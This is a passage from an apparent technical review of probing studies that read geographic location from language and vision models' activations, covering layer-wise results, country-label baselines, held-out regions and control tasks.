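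The third missing control is a comparison with the coordinates the model writes. After recording the activations, researchers could let the model finish its answer and fit a second probe to the written coordinates instead of the true ones. Photos that the model places wrongly would be the most informative. If the late layers predicted the written coordinates better than the true ones on these photos, the probe would mainly be decoding the model's answer. If a probe trained on true coordinates was more accurate than the written answers, some usable location information might not be reaching the text, although the probe could also be correcting systematic errors in the answers.

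Researchers could also fit a probe with one question and test it with another. In LLaVA-1.5, Yu and Lee found that changing "show" to "feature" in the question about animals lowered their breed classifiers' accuracy by about 40% at layer 13. Accuracy recovered in deeper layers, where both questions led to the same answer. When they asked for "1" or "0" instead of "yes" or "no", accuracy rose from layer 12 to layer 15 and then fell, which suggests that the later layers depend more on the form of the answer.

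Locatelli and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each condition, so their results do not show whether the models encode location in the same way after different questions. Applying the probe trained on the coordinates question to activations from the city question would test this. If the probe worked in the middle layers but failed in the last ones, the middle layers would hold a more general representation of the place than the last layers, where it would be tied to the requested answer.

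## Layer-by-layer probes of text-only language models

A probe may read location less accurately in late layers because the location information fades or because the probe is reading the wrong token. These explanations are easier to separate with place names than with photos, because a name sits at known positions in the input and researchers can probe the exact token where the model processes it. Gurnee and Tegmark did this in the study that supplied the method for the photo probes.

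### Place names as inputs

Gurnee and Tegmark took the names and coordinates of 39,585 places from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. The places include towns, natural features and structures, such as Los Angeles, the Caspian Sea and St. Peter's Basilica. They included only places whose Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views between 2018 and 2020, so that a language model had a fair chance of recognizing them. Two other sets contain 29,997 places in the United States and 19,838 in New York City.

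The researchers ran each name through a model and recorded the residual stream at the name's last token, the only one that can draw on all the others. About a quarter of the names ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa", so the probe would have read a token that itself names the location. The researchers changed these to the form "Iowa's Dallas County". The probe then no longer reads the state's own token, though attention can still carry "Iowa" to the last token.

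The data have known biases. English Wikipedia over-represents English-speaking countries, and the United Kingdom has many more railway stations in the dataset than any other country. A probe could therefore gain accuracy by learning that stations tend to be British.

### Scores that rise and level off

Gurnee and Tegmark tested three Llama-2 models and six smaller models from the Pythia family. In both families, R² rises smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levels off. Larger models score higher, and Llama-2 models score clearly higher than Pythia models. The researchers suspect the gap between the families exists because Llama-2 was trained on two trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

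The table gives R² at 60% of each Llama-2 model's depth. The non-linear probe is an MLP with one hidden layer of 256 units.

| Model | Probe | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Linear | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
| Llama-2 7B | Non-linear | 0.897 | 0.819 | 0.204 |
| Llama-2 13B | Linear | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| Llama-2 13B | Non-linear | 0.916 | 0.824 | 0.230 |
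| Llama-2 70B | Linear | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 |
| Llama-2 70B | Non-linear | 0.926 | 0.869 | 0.312 |

On world places, non-linear probes score only 0.015 to 0.020 higher than linear ones. Because the linear scores are already high, this still reduces the typical error by 7% to 10%. In New York City, where most of the places are obscure, non-linear probes do worse than linear ones in all three models. Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that location is linearly decodable, and the small gains on world places are consistent with that.

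The world scores are far above most scores for photos, but the two tasks are too different to compare directly, because a name usually identifies one place and a photo of a meal may fit thousands. The text probes also had about 31,700 training examples, compared with 4,000 for the photo probes. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) finds part of the signal in static word embeddings, so some of it doesn't depend on processing the name in context. The probes also do worse on countries left out of their training data.

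### Questions placed before the name

Gurnee and Tegmark also put different texts in front of each name. Adding "What is the latitude and longitude of" or a hint that the place was in the United States or New York made little or no difference to the scores. Adding ten random tokens lowered the scores by an amount that surprised the researchers, and writing the names in capitals lowered them less. Capitals probably break a name into unfamiliar pieces that are harder for the early layers to combine into one unit.

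This text result is compatible with the rise in Qwen's score for photos after a question about coordinates. In the text experiment, the question came before the name, and the probe read the name's last token in every condition. In the photo experiment, the probe probably moved to the end of the question. The text result therefore shows that a question hardly changes how the model represents the place, but it doesn't measure how much location information reaches the end of a question.

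The harm done by random tokens confirms that earlier text can affect the name's vector, so the question's small effect needs another explanation. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest that the small effect comes from how these models learn. Almost any question or statement could follow a place name, so a model predicts better if it computes facts about the place before the text shows which one is needed. If location is among those facts, asking for it adds little to the vector.

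Gurnee and Tegmark trained a probe to predict the publication dates of newspaper headlines. Its score rose notably when they added a full stop to each headline and read that token instead of the last word. A token after the item can therefore hold a better summary than the item's own last token, at least when the item is a whole sentence.

### Smaller models and other families

In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) repeated the test on many more models with nearly the same set of places. They inserted each name into the question "Where is X in the world?" and again read the name's last token. Even very small models encoded some location information, and scores rose steadily with size within each family. BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, matched a Pythia model three times its size.

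Their best layer was generally the last one, even though scores plateau from halfway. Tiny differences decide which layer scores highest on a plateau, but if those differences were due to chance alone, the best layers would be scattered over the whole second half. Scores in these models therefore probably still rise slightly towards the end. Either way, location doesn't fade at the name's position, whereas it does at Gemma's last token after a photo with no prompt.

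Godey and colleagues also checked whether larger models score higher merely because they give the probe more activations. They joined each vector to a copy of itself, and the scores fell slightly. This check can't settle the question, because the copies give the probe no new way to fit the data. Ridge regression on the duplicated vectors makes exactly the same predictions as ridge regression on the original vectors with half the penalty.

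The regional pattern resembles the one for photos. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, errors were largest in Oceania, South Asia and South America. Larger Pythia models did better on every continent, but the gap between continents did not narrow significantly. Errors tended to be smaller for places in countries named more often in the training text, while a place's population made no difference.

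Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, studied DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, each with fewer than two billion parameters. They gave the models the prompt "The latitude and longitude of [city] is". In DeBERTa-v2, the linear probe's error fell with depth and stabilized around layer 12, and GPT-Neo showed a similar trend. GPT-Neo has 24 layers, so its error levels off about halfway through the network, as in Llama-2.

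This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chen and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens. The average mixes the city's name with the end of the prompt, so we can't use it to tell whether the two positions have different curves. Chen and colleagues also added the administrative district to each name, as in "London, Ontario", which gives the model a direct clue to the location.

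Unlike Gurnee and Tegmark, Chen and colleagues found that non-linear probes consistently did better than linear ones, especially for GPT-Neo. Their two models are smaller than any Llama-2 model and may encode location less linearly. The averaging and the fitting method could also contribute. The formula they give for their linear probe has no penalty on large weights.

Some probes were trained to minimize distance along the earth's surface instead of squared error in degrees. The depth curves looked much the same, but the predicted maps improved. GPT-Neo's predicted locations for Chinese and Japanese cities overlapped with squared error but separated clearly by country with surface distance.

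### Reading just before the answer

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, moved the reading position to the start of the model's answer. They took descriptions of locations from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London, such as "Three blocks from the nearest beach", and asked the model for the coordinates of each location. They then began the model's reply with the description followed by "is at", and probed the point where the coordinates would come next.

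They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B. The last two also accept images, but this experiment used only text. In most settings, the error fell substantially towards the later layers and was lowest near the final one.

The experiment differs from the place-name studies in several ways. It used an MLP probe, so the curves don't show whether location is linearly readable, and it sampled only five layers per model. All the locations lie within one city, which requires much finer distinctions than a world map. Most of the models had also been trained further on the same pairs of locations and descriptions, and they had lower errors than the untuned versions. This training could have strengthened the location information in the late layers, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary pretrained models.

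### How position and task could determine the best layer

The way language models recall facts may explain why these curves differ. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how GPT-2 and GPT-J complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They found that the early MLPs add facts about the subject, here Beats Music, to the vector at the subject's last token. To measure this, they listed the 50 words most strongly favoured by the vector at each of several positions. At the subject's last token, the share of these words that also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject rose with depth to nearly 50%, much higher than at other positions.

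Attention then carries the required fact to the end of the sentence. When Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the subject, the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60%, with the largest drop in the middle and upper layers. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) also found that information about the subject reaches the last token mainly in later layers, although other steps in the process varied between models.

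If models recall locations in the same way, a probe at the name should improve through the early and middle layers and then level off. A probe at the end of a question should improve in later layers, after attention has copied the location there. If the input doesn't request anything, a probe at its end may recover little location information at any layer. Results so far mostly match these predictions.

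| Study | Input | Position read | Where location is most readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and Tegmark | Place name, with or without a prompt before it | Last token of the name | Second half, nearly level |
| Godey and colleagues | Question containing a place name | Last token of the name | Generally the last layer |
| Chen and colleagues | Prompt containing a city name | Average of all tokens | Level from about layer 12 |
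| Chu and colleagues | Request for coordinates, with the answer begun | Just before the coordinates | Near the last layer |
| Locatelli and colleagues | Photo alone | Last token of the input | Early language-model layers |
| Locatelli and colleagues | Photo and request for coordinates | Last token of the input | Later layers than without the request |

Token position alone doesn't determine which layer is best for probing, because a late position doesn't always have a late best layer. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes probes on GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models that Chu and colleagues used, in a grid task. The probes used activations from the end of the prompt at layers 7, 15 and 23 to predict what each square contained. Overall accuracy was highest at layer 15 and had declined by layer 23. In the Airbnb task, the model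 had to write coordinates next, whereas an agent choosing a move may no longer need the whole grid once it has settled on a direction. The task therefore seems to determine whether probes can still read location from the last layers.

The amount of training data could also explain part of the contrast with photos. The text probes for Llama-2 7B had nearly eight training examples per activation, so even a complete failure to set λ would lower an R² of 0.88 by only about 0.02. The photo probes for Gemma 3 4B had fewer than two, so they are much more sensitive to a poor choice of λ. The curves for place names could therefore be flat partly because the fit depends less on λ, and not only because the reading position is better.

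Researchers could separate these explanations by asking Llama-2 "Where is X in the world?" and fitting probes at every layer to both the last token of the name and the question mark. Both sets of probes would use the same model, places and number of training examples. If position matters, probe performance at the question mark should start near zero and rise in later layers than it does at the name. Repeating the test with "How old is X?" would show how much of the late rise depends on asking for a location.

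### Fitting curved functions of location

All the ridge probes described so far predict latitude and longitude, but other functions of location may be easier to read from a model's activations. For example, the activations might distinguish the coasts of the United States from the interior. This function is high in the west, low in the middle and high again in the east, so it doesn't correspond to either coordinate. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduced the Manifold Probe to find such functions.

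An ordinary probe has a fixed target and learns only the weights. The Manifold Probe learns the target as well. If zᵢ stands for the coordinates of place i and xᵢ for its activations, the method chooses a function f, weights w and a constant b that minimize

Σᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂J(f)

The first term is the error in predicting f from the activations. The second is the ridge penalty, and J(f) penalizes functions that bend sharply, which prevents f from fitting each place separately. The method requires f to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the training places, because otherwise it could choose f = 0 everywhere and predict it perfectly. After finding the most predictable function, or feature, it searches for the next one that is uncorrelated with those already found.

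For each feature fᵢ, a second regression finds the direction uᵢ in which the activations change with that feature. Multiplying each direction by its feature and adding the results gives φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …. As z moves across the map, φ(z) traces a curved surface in activation space, which is the manifold in the method's name.

Modell applied the probe to Llama-2 7B, fitting it on half of 17,381 places from Gurnee and Tegmark's American set and testing it on the other half. The features' predictability rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, so this pattern doesn't depend on using raw coordinates as the target. Three features were much more predictable than the rest at every layer, and the best of them had a higher test R² than either latitude or longitude.

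Modell then recombined the top 32 features at layer 16 so that each was close to zero over most of the map. Many of the resulting features corresponded to individual states. A linear formula can therefore roughly separate many states, which a regression on two coordinates wouldn't reveal. Astruc and colleagues found much the same with photos when they predicted countries instead of coordinates.

Either a continuous map or a collection of regional labels could produce the state features, so they don't show which one Llama-2 has. Modell tested whether changing the activations along the manifold alters the model's answers, but only for release dates of songs, films and books, not for places.

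The method could show whether DINOv2 or Gemma holds location in a form that latitude and longitude don't capture. However, Modell estimates that large models may require tens of thousands of examples, unless the number of dimensions is reduced first. Locatelli and colleagues' image sets are much smaller, so researchers would probably have to reduce the dimensions of the activations.

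## Baselines and held-out regions

### How country labels can imitate a map

A linear probe can score well on latitude and longitude even if the model's activations contain only country labels and nothing like a map. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this objection to their own results. Suppose that the activations mark each place as French, Brazilian or Japanese, with a separate direction for each country, and hold no other information about location. The probe can then predict latitude as

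46 × France − 10 × Brazil + 36 × Japan

where each country's name stands for 1 if the place is in that country and 0 if it isn't. The probe puts every French place at 46 degrees north, every Brazilian place at 10 degrees south and every Japanese place at 36 degrees north.

If each country supplies a third of the places, the mean latitude is 24 degrees and the variance between countries is (22² + 34² + 12²)/3 ≈ 595. If latitudes within each country have a standard deviation of 3 degrees, the variance within countries is 9. R² is then 1 − 9/(595 + 9) ≈ 0.985. The model's activations provided only the country labels, and the probe learned the three latitudes from its training data. If a researcher swapped the latitudes of France and Brazil in the training and test data, a probe trained on the same activations would fit this false map and again score about 0.985.

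The country-mean baseline measures how well a real place's coordinates can be predicted from its country alone. It assigns each place the average coordinates of the training places in its true country. In *World Properties without World Models*, Elan Barenholtz computed this baseline for the world places that Gurnee and Tegmark had collected. It reached an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than a probe on any Llama-2 model (0.88 to 0.91).

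A score of 0.9 on these places doesn't require information finer than the country. But the baseline is given the correct country, whereas a language model has to infer it from the name, so the comparison doesn't show that Llama-2 holds only country labels.

### Static word vectors on the same places

Barenholtz also replaced Llama-2's activations with static word embeddings of the same names. A static embedding gives each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that occur near it in a large collection of text. The study used three sets of embeddings, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText, each with 300 numbers per word. It represented a name such as "Caspian Sea" by the average of its words' vectors, with no network processing the name in context. Ridge regression on these averages reached an R² of 0.50 with GloVe, 0.56 with Word2Vec and 0.59 with fastText, compared with 0.88 for Llama-2 7B.

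Vocabulary can reveal location because neighbouring places share languages, institutions and climates. In GloVe, the names of eastern places tend to be more similar to British spellings such as "organising", and the names of western places to words such as "UCLA" and "Anaheim". Removing the directions spanned by 68 country names lowered R² for latitude only from 0.47 to about 0.38, which means that much of the signal comes from other words.

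An average of word vectors can't distinguish places that share a name. Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, based on the words around links to the article and on the articles linked with it. The table covers the 5,984 test places that have such a vector, with latitude first in each pair of numbers. Barenholtz calculated the within-country correlation by subtracting each country's mean from both the predictions and the true coordinates, then correlating what remained.

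| Representation | R² | Within-country correlation | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

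The article vectors match Pythia on R², which depends mostly on the largest errors, but their median error is twice Pythia's. They have an advantage over both language models because each vector is already matched to the right place, while a language model must infer which place a name refers to. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the place list.

Llama-2's input vectors, averaged over the tokens of a name, do about as well as the static embeddings (0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude). The rest of Llama-2's score must come from its layers processing the name, which fits the rise in its score at deeper layers.

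### Position within countries

Most of Llama-2's advantage over static vectors comes from assigning places to the right country. On the 6,690 test places with GloVe vectors, Llama-2's within-country correlation is only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Squared, these correlations correspond to about 12% of the variation in latitude and 5% of the variation in longitude within countries.

Barenholtz also replaced each prediction from the Llama-2 probe with the average prediction for the place's true country. This discarded the probe's predictions about position within countries, yet R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Part of the increase must come from places that the probe had put in or near the wrong country, since the replacement corrects these errors.

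In another experiment in the same study, Barenholtz subtracted from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear formula could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. The within-country correlation rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The activations therefore contain considerably more information about position within countries than the ordinary probe recovers. The ordinary probe misses it because about 96% of the variance lies between countries, so sorting places by country reduces the least-squares error far more than ordering them within one.

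The new probe's R² was at most 0.01, which is close to what a correlation of 0.55 within countries allows. Only 4% of the variance in latitude lies within countries, and a correlation of 0.55 explains about 30% of that, or 0.04 × 0.30 ≈ 0.012 of the total. When Barenholtz also removed what the static vectors could predict, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. Word associations therefore account for part of the ordering within countries, but much of it remains without them.

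Country labels could produce Llama-2's world scores but not its high scores on American places, which could come from state labels. Barenholtz tested no model larger than Llama-2 7B, and the 70B model might order places within countries better.

### Held-out countries

In a random split, almost every test place is in the same country as some of the training places, so the probe can learn where each country lies. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained probes with one country left out at a time and tested each probe on the missing country. For Llama-2 70B, the average proximity error (the share of candidate places closer to the true location than the prediction is) rose from 0.071 when the country was in the training data to 0.164 when it was left out. Random predictions would score 0.5.

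Leaving out one American state at a time raised the error from 0.121 to 0.188. The method nearly failed within New York City, where leaving out a borough raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433.

Gurnee and Tegmark found that the probes tended to place a country held out of training in the right direction relative to other places, but not at the right coordinates. They call this "weak evidence" that the model has its own coordinate system and that the probe memorizes how to convert it into latitude and longitude. If the model encoded only country labels, the probe would have no training example for the held-out country's label, so it could not place the country.

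Labels for larger regions could also produce this result. If the activations mark places as Slavic-speaking or Mediterranean, for example, a probe can put Croatia roughly in the right area without training on any Croatian places. About 29% of the places in Barenholtz's version of the data are in Europe, so a prediction in the right continent but the wrong country can easily have a proximity error of 0.16. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a hierarchy of labels could explain their result. They suspect the model uses a mesh of reference points at several scales and represents each place as a combination of the nearest ones.

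They also left out one type of place at a time, such as natural features, when training the probe, and the error for Llama-2 70B rose only from 0.113 to 0.147. This suggests that the model encodes location similarly for cities and lakes. But a city and a lake in the same country would also share a country label, so the test can't show whether the model encodes a map or only country labels.

### Held-out continents

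Barenholtz ran a harder version of the test by leaving out whole continents. The table gives the median error in degrees, with latitude first.

| Continent left out | GloVe | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 24.7 / 32.9 | 19.5 / 16.9 |
| Americas | 19.1 / 141.9 | 26.6 / 152.5 |
| Asia | 12.0 / 76.9 | 6.5 / 70.3 |
| Europe | 37.8 / 38.7 | 34.4 / 23.6 |
| Oceania | 61.2 / 168.2 | 54.4 / 147.8 |
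| None (random split) | 12 / 34 | 3 / 8 |

Over all five continents, Llama-2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. Every other representation also scored below zero, including the article vectors (−0.03 and −0.68).

A predictor that always gave the training mean would score below zero on a held-out continent, so a negative score here doesn't necessarily mean that the probe does worse than a guess made without the activations. Leaving out a continent moves the training mean away from it. If the continent has a share p of all places and its centre lies a distance d from the overall mean, its centre lies d/(1 − p) from the mean of the remaining places. The Americas have about 31% of the places, so leaving them out increases this distance by a factor of about 1.4 and roughly doubles its square.

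With the Americas held out, the Llama-2 probe's median longitude error is 152.5 degrees, about what it would be if the probe always guessed the average longitude of the other four continents' places. That average is probably around 57 degrees east, and places in the Americas average roughly 90 degrees west, a difference of about 147 degrees. For Asia, a similar estimate gives an error of about 100 degrees, and the probe's error is 70.3. The activations therefore seem to help somewhat with the longitude of Asia and hardly at all with that of the Americas.

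Leaving out a continent tests extrapolation, because the probe has to predict coordinates outside its training range. Leaving out only France mostly tests interpolation, because the training data still include Spain, Germany and Britain. Success on the continent test would be strong evidence for a global coordinate system. Failure wouldn't rule out a smooth map, because a linear formula fitted to one part of the map may not hold for another.

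### How word statistics could produce a map

The success of static vectors might suggest that a probe reads mere word associations instead of a map. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show that these two explanations can overlap. Their theory starts from how often two words occur together compared with what chance would predict:

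Mᵢⱼ ≈ log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ))

Here Pᵢ and Pⱼ are the frequencies of the two words, and Pᵢⱼ is how often they occur near each other. Methods such as Word2Vec learn vectors that reproduce the strongest patterns in the table M.

Suppose that, for place names, M depends only on the distance between places, and that nearby places occur together more often than distant ones. If the places are evenly spaced, the patterns in M are waves across the map, and the slowest waves are usually the strongest. A slow wave might rise steadily from south to north, so a linear probe can read latitude from it. Faster waves add detail, and with r waves, the unexplained share of the squared coordinates falls roughly as 1/√r on a two-dimensional map, so quadrupling the number of waves roughly halves it.

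Karkada and colleagues compared this theory with the vectors for the 48 contiguous American states. In word embeddings, text embeddings and the activations of a language model, the strongest patterns varied slowly across the map, much as the theory predicted. Word statistics can therefore produce smooth geographic patterns without labels for countries or states.

Such a map can also form without direct co-occurrences between the names on it. Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between names of months from their Wikipedia statistics, and the month vectors still formed a circle in the right order. Other seasonal words preserved the pattern. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August". They expect many words besides place names to carry information about location in the same way, but they tested removal only on months.

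The wave theory could also explain the failure on held-out continents. A wave that rises from Africa to Japan may fall across the Pacific, so weights fitted without the Americas can give badly wrong longitudes for them. However, co-occurrence can't depend only on distance across the whole globe. English-language texts probably mention Australia together with Britain more often than the distance between them would suggest. The geographic test covered only one country, where shared language and institutions matter less.

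Static vectors show that much of the location information a probe finds in a language model is available from word statistics alone, but they don't settle whether language models contain maps. To show that Llama-2 has learned something more, researchers would have to find structure that those statistics lack, such as Llama-2's better ordering of places within countries.

### What country labels could explain in photos

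Locatelli and colleagues do not report a country-mean baseline or held-out regions for photos. All their scores are below 0.96, the score obtained on place names by using true country labels, so recognizing countries could in principle explain their results.

A simple calculation gives the accuracy this would require. Suppose that 96% of the variance in the photos' coordinates also lies between countries. A predictor recognizes the country of a share q of the photos and answers with that country's mean, and for all other photos it gives the world mean. If the photos it can't place are spread like the rest, its R² is

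1 − [0.04q + (1 − q)] = 0.96q

LLaVA-1.5's score of 0.75 on landmarks would then require identifying the correct country for 78% of the photos, DINOv2-giant's 0.48 would require 50%, and Qwen's 0.88 with a prompt would require 92%. These figures are rough, because a real probe also mistakes countries for their neighbours, which lowers the score only a little, and for distant countries, which lowers it a lot. Accuracy around this level is plausible for the better models, since the best CLIP model identified the correct country for 73% of the WikiTiLo photos, though these came from only 30 countries.

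It is therefore unclear whether training with text mainly helps a model recognize countries or also helps it order places within them. The within-country correlation would help separate the two. If CLIP-large led DINOv2-giant by much less on this measure than on R², most of its advantage would come from recognizing countries. The calculation needs only the existing activations and coordinates, though countries with only a few photos would contribute little.

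### Random folds and nearby photos

Locatelli and colleagues used five random folds, so photos from the same geographic cell often end up in both the fitting and the test data. If a cell has the maximum of five photos, the chance that a given test photo shares its cell with at least one fitting photo is 1 − 0.2⁴ ≈ 99.8%. With two photos in a cell, the chance is 80%. The landmark set has only one photo per landmark, but the fitting data can still include a nearby landmark, such as a church across the square.

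Standard geolocation tests built from Flickr photos have a more extreme form of the same weakness. Wei and colleagues measured how far each test photo lies from the nearest training photo. The median distance was 81 metres for Im2GPS3k when the training data was MP16-Pro, a large Flickr collection, and 86.5% of the test photos had a training photo within one kilometre. For OpenStreetView-5M, which keeps training and test photos apart, the median was 4.3 kilometres and only 0.1% had one within a kilometre. Locatelli and colleagues fitted each probe on only about 4,000 photos, so their test photos are probably much farther than 81 metres from the nearest fitting photo, but they don't report the distances.

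Spatial cross-validation, which divides the data by region instead of at random, is a standard remedy among researchers who map forests and other natural resources. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) used it to test a model that predicts the mass of trees in central African forests from satellite and environmental data. R² fell from 0.53 with random folds to 0.14 when they held out one of 44 regional clusters at a time.

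They also removed all training data within a chosen radius of each test point. R² dropped to about 0.15 at 50 kilometres and to almost zero beyond 100 kilometres. A model given only geographic coordinates did about as well as the original at every radius. The original model had apparently used its satellite and environmental data mainly to identify each test point's location, then predicted a value typical of nearby forest.

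Leakage can also inflate scores on ordinary photos. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026), a study of this effect in object detection, reports a validation score of 80.0 on wheat images with a random split, but 61.5 on a separate test set. When the split kept similar images together, the validation score fell to 70.0 while the test score stayed about the same, at 62.5.

Leakage from nearby training data doesn't always inflate accuracy. *Fields of The World* (2024) reports a test on satellite images of farmland in which some test patches bordered training patches and others didn't. The accuracy of the predicted field boundaries didn't differ significantly between the two groups in any country. Researchers therefore have to measure leakage for each dataset.

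Whether a location probe should be tested on photos taken near its training photos depends on the question. A probe might learn that a particular style of tram indicates Lisbon, which helps it locate new photos of Lisbon. Random folds are suitable for measuring this ability, but less suitable for testing whether the activations arrange places by latitude and longitude, because a probe could get the same score by learning a separate visual clue for each city.

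Fitting the probe without photos from within 100, 500 and 1,000 kilometres of each test photo would help to distinguish these cases. If the score fell to zero at a few hundred kilometres, the probe would depend on local clues. If it declined slowly, photos from surrounding regions would be enough to place a photo roughly, as one would expect if the model encoded a map or labels for large regions. This test mostly avoids the extrapolation required when a whole continent is left out, at least for test photos that still have fitting photos on every side.

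### Visual baselines

A photo has no direct equivalent of a static word vector, but several simple features could serve as a similar baseline. Each would be tested with the same ridge regression and the same folds as the model's activations.

One possible baseline would predict location from the distribution of colours in each photo and estimates of how much vegetation or snow it shows. Ploton and colleagues reversed their model to predict coordinates from the satellite and environmental variables, and the typical error was only about 25 kilometres within central Africa. Photos contain far less information about climate than rainfall and temperature measurements, but their colours, vegetation and snow still narrow down the location.

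A baseline using scene labels would measure how well the type of scene predicts location. An ordinary classifier could assign each photo probabilities for categories such as "temple", "ski slope" and "rice field". These labels should help most on mixed collections. They should help less on the Flickr photos, which Locatelli and colleagues had already sorted by subject, since the label "street" distinguishes almost nothing within the streets set. ViT-large, which learned only from category labels, scored 0.24 on streets and 0.26 on landmarks, which gives some idea of what a rich set of labels could achieve.

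The baseline most closely related to Barenholtz's test would use recognized text. Software could read the words on signs and shopfronts, and the average of their static word vectors would represent the photo. If this baseline came close to LLaVA-1.5's score of 0.72 on signs, reading alone could explain it.

The last candidate is a network with the same architecture as the model under study but random weights. Its score would show how much location information the probe can get from the pixels and architecture alone. It would probably be close to zero, since even a trained masked autoencoder, ViT-MAE-base, averages only 0.03. The autoencoder's low score already shows that ridge regression on a few thousand photos can't extract much location information from just any image features, so the high scores of CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 must depend on what those models learned.

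### Control tasks

A baseline changes the features that go into a probe, while a control task keeps the features and changes the labels the probe is trained to predict. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the method for probes that predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. Each distinct word receives a random label from the same 45 categories and keeps it wherever it occurs, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorizing the one assigned to each word.

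A linear probe on the language model ELMo reached 97.2% accuracy on real labels and 71.2% on random ones. Hewitt and Liang call the difference, here 26.0 points, the probe's selectivity. A non-linear probe reached 97.3% on real labels but 92.8% on random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The non-linear probe's accuracy on real labels is therefore weaker evidence about the model.

Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Comparisons of location probes across layers could have the same problem if country identity is easier to read in some layers than in others.

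The simplest location control would give each photo the coordinates of another photo chosen at random. Nothing learned from the fitting photos would then help on the test photos, so a well-fitted probe should score about zero. A score far below zero would show that the penalty is too weak, a likely cause of Gemma's negative scores. But this control can't show whether the probe relies on country labels.

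Random labels used as a baseline have to account for the groups in the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes two such controls for probes that predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will help a model answer correctly. One gives all states at the same position in the chain a single random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among those states.

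The first control would be a scrambled world map, in which every country moves to a random location but keeps its internal layout. If the activations encoded only country labels, the probe would do about equally well on both maps. If they encoded a smooth map, the probe should do better on the true one, especially with few photos per country.

The second control would shuffle coordinates among the photos from each country. R² would hardly change even if the activations contained detailed information about position within countries, because so little of the variance in coordinates is within countries. Researchers should therefore compare the within-country correlations, which would fall to about zero after shuffling.

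A high score on the scrambled map would need careful interpretation. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorize, but the score also depends on what the activations contain. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that uses the language model itself as the probe reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels. This made it look like the least selective method, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for such a task is a pure memorizer, so the task has little in common with real language.

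This dependence on the activations helps in the scrambled-map test, because the probe can succeed on new photos only if the activations reveal which country each photo shows. The probe's score on the scrambled map would therefore measure country recognition, and how much higher it scored on the true map would measure how far the activations also reflect the countries' real arrangement.

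## Tests of whether the model uses the information

Baselines and control tasks help establish what information a layer's activations contain, but they can't show whether the model uses that information when it writes a caption or answers a question. Researchers train a probe after the model is finished and never connect it to the model's output, which Belinkov counts among the main limitations of probing. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers need an intervention, in which they change the activations and check whether the output changes.

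### Why a model can hold information it doesn't use

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained text models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used only sentences whose main verb was in the past tense, so knowing the tense could not help with the task. Probes on these models still distinguished past from present with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was nearly the same for models trained on mixed tenses.

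Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the models started with. When the models started with random vectors instead, probe accuracy fell to between 61% and 63%. LLaVA-1.5's separately trained CLIP encoder may likewise pass on location information whether or not the language model needs it.

A network can also encode details that were never useful. Ravichander and colleagues gave models an artificial task, comparing the first letters of two strings, and inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. Probes detected the c well above chance, though less well in smaller networks, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain more irrelevant details.

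### Removing a property

If a model relies on a property, deleting that property from its activations should harm its output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, delete a property by training a linear classifier to predict it and removing the directions the classifier uses. If W holds the classifier's weights and h the activations, they choose a projection P for which WPh = 0. They then train a new classifier on what remains and repeat until no classifier does better than always giving the most common answer. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

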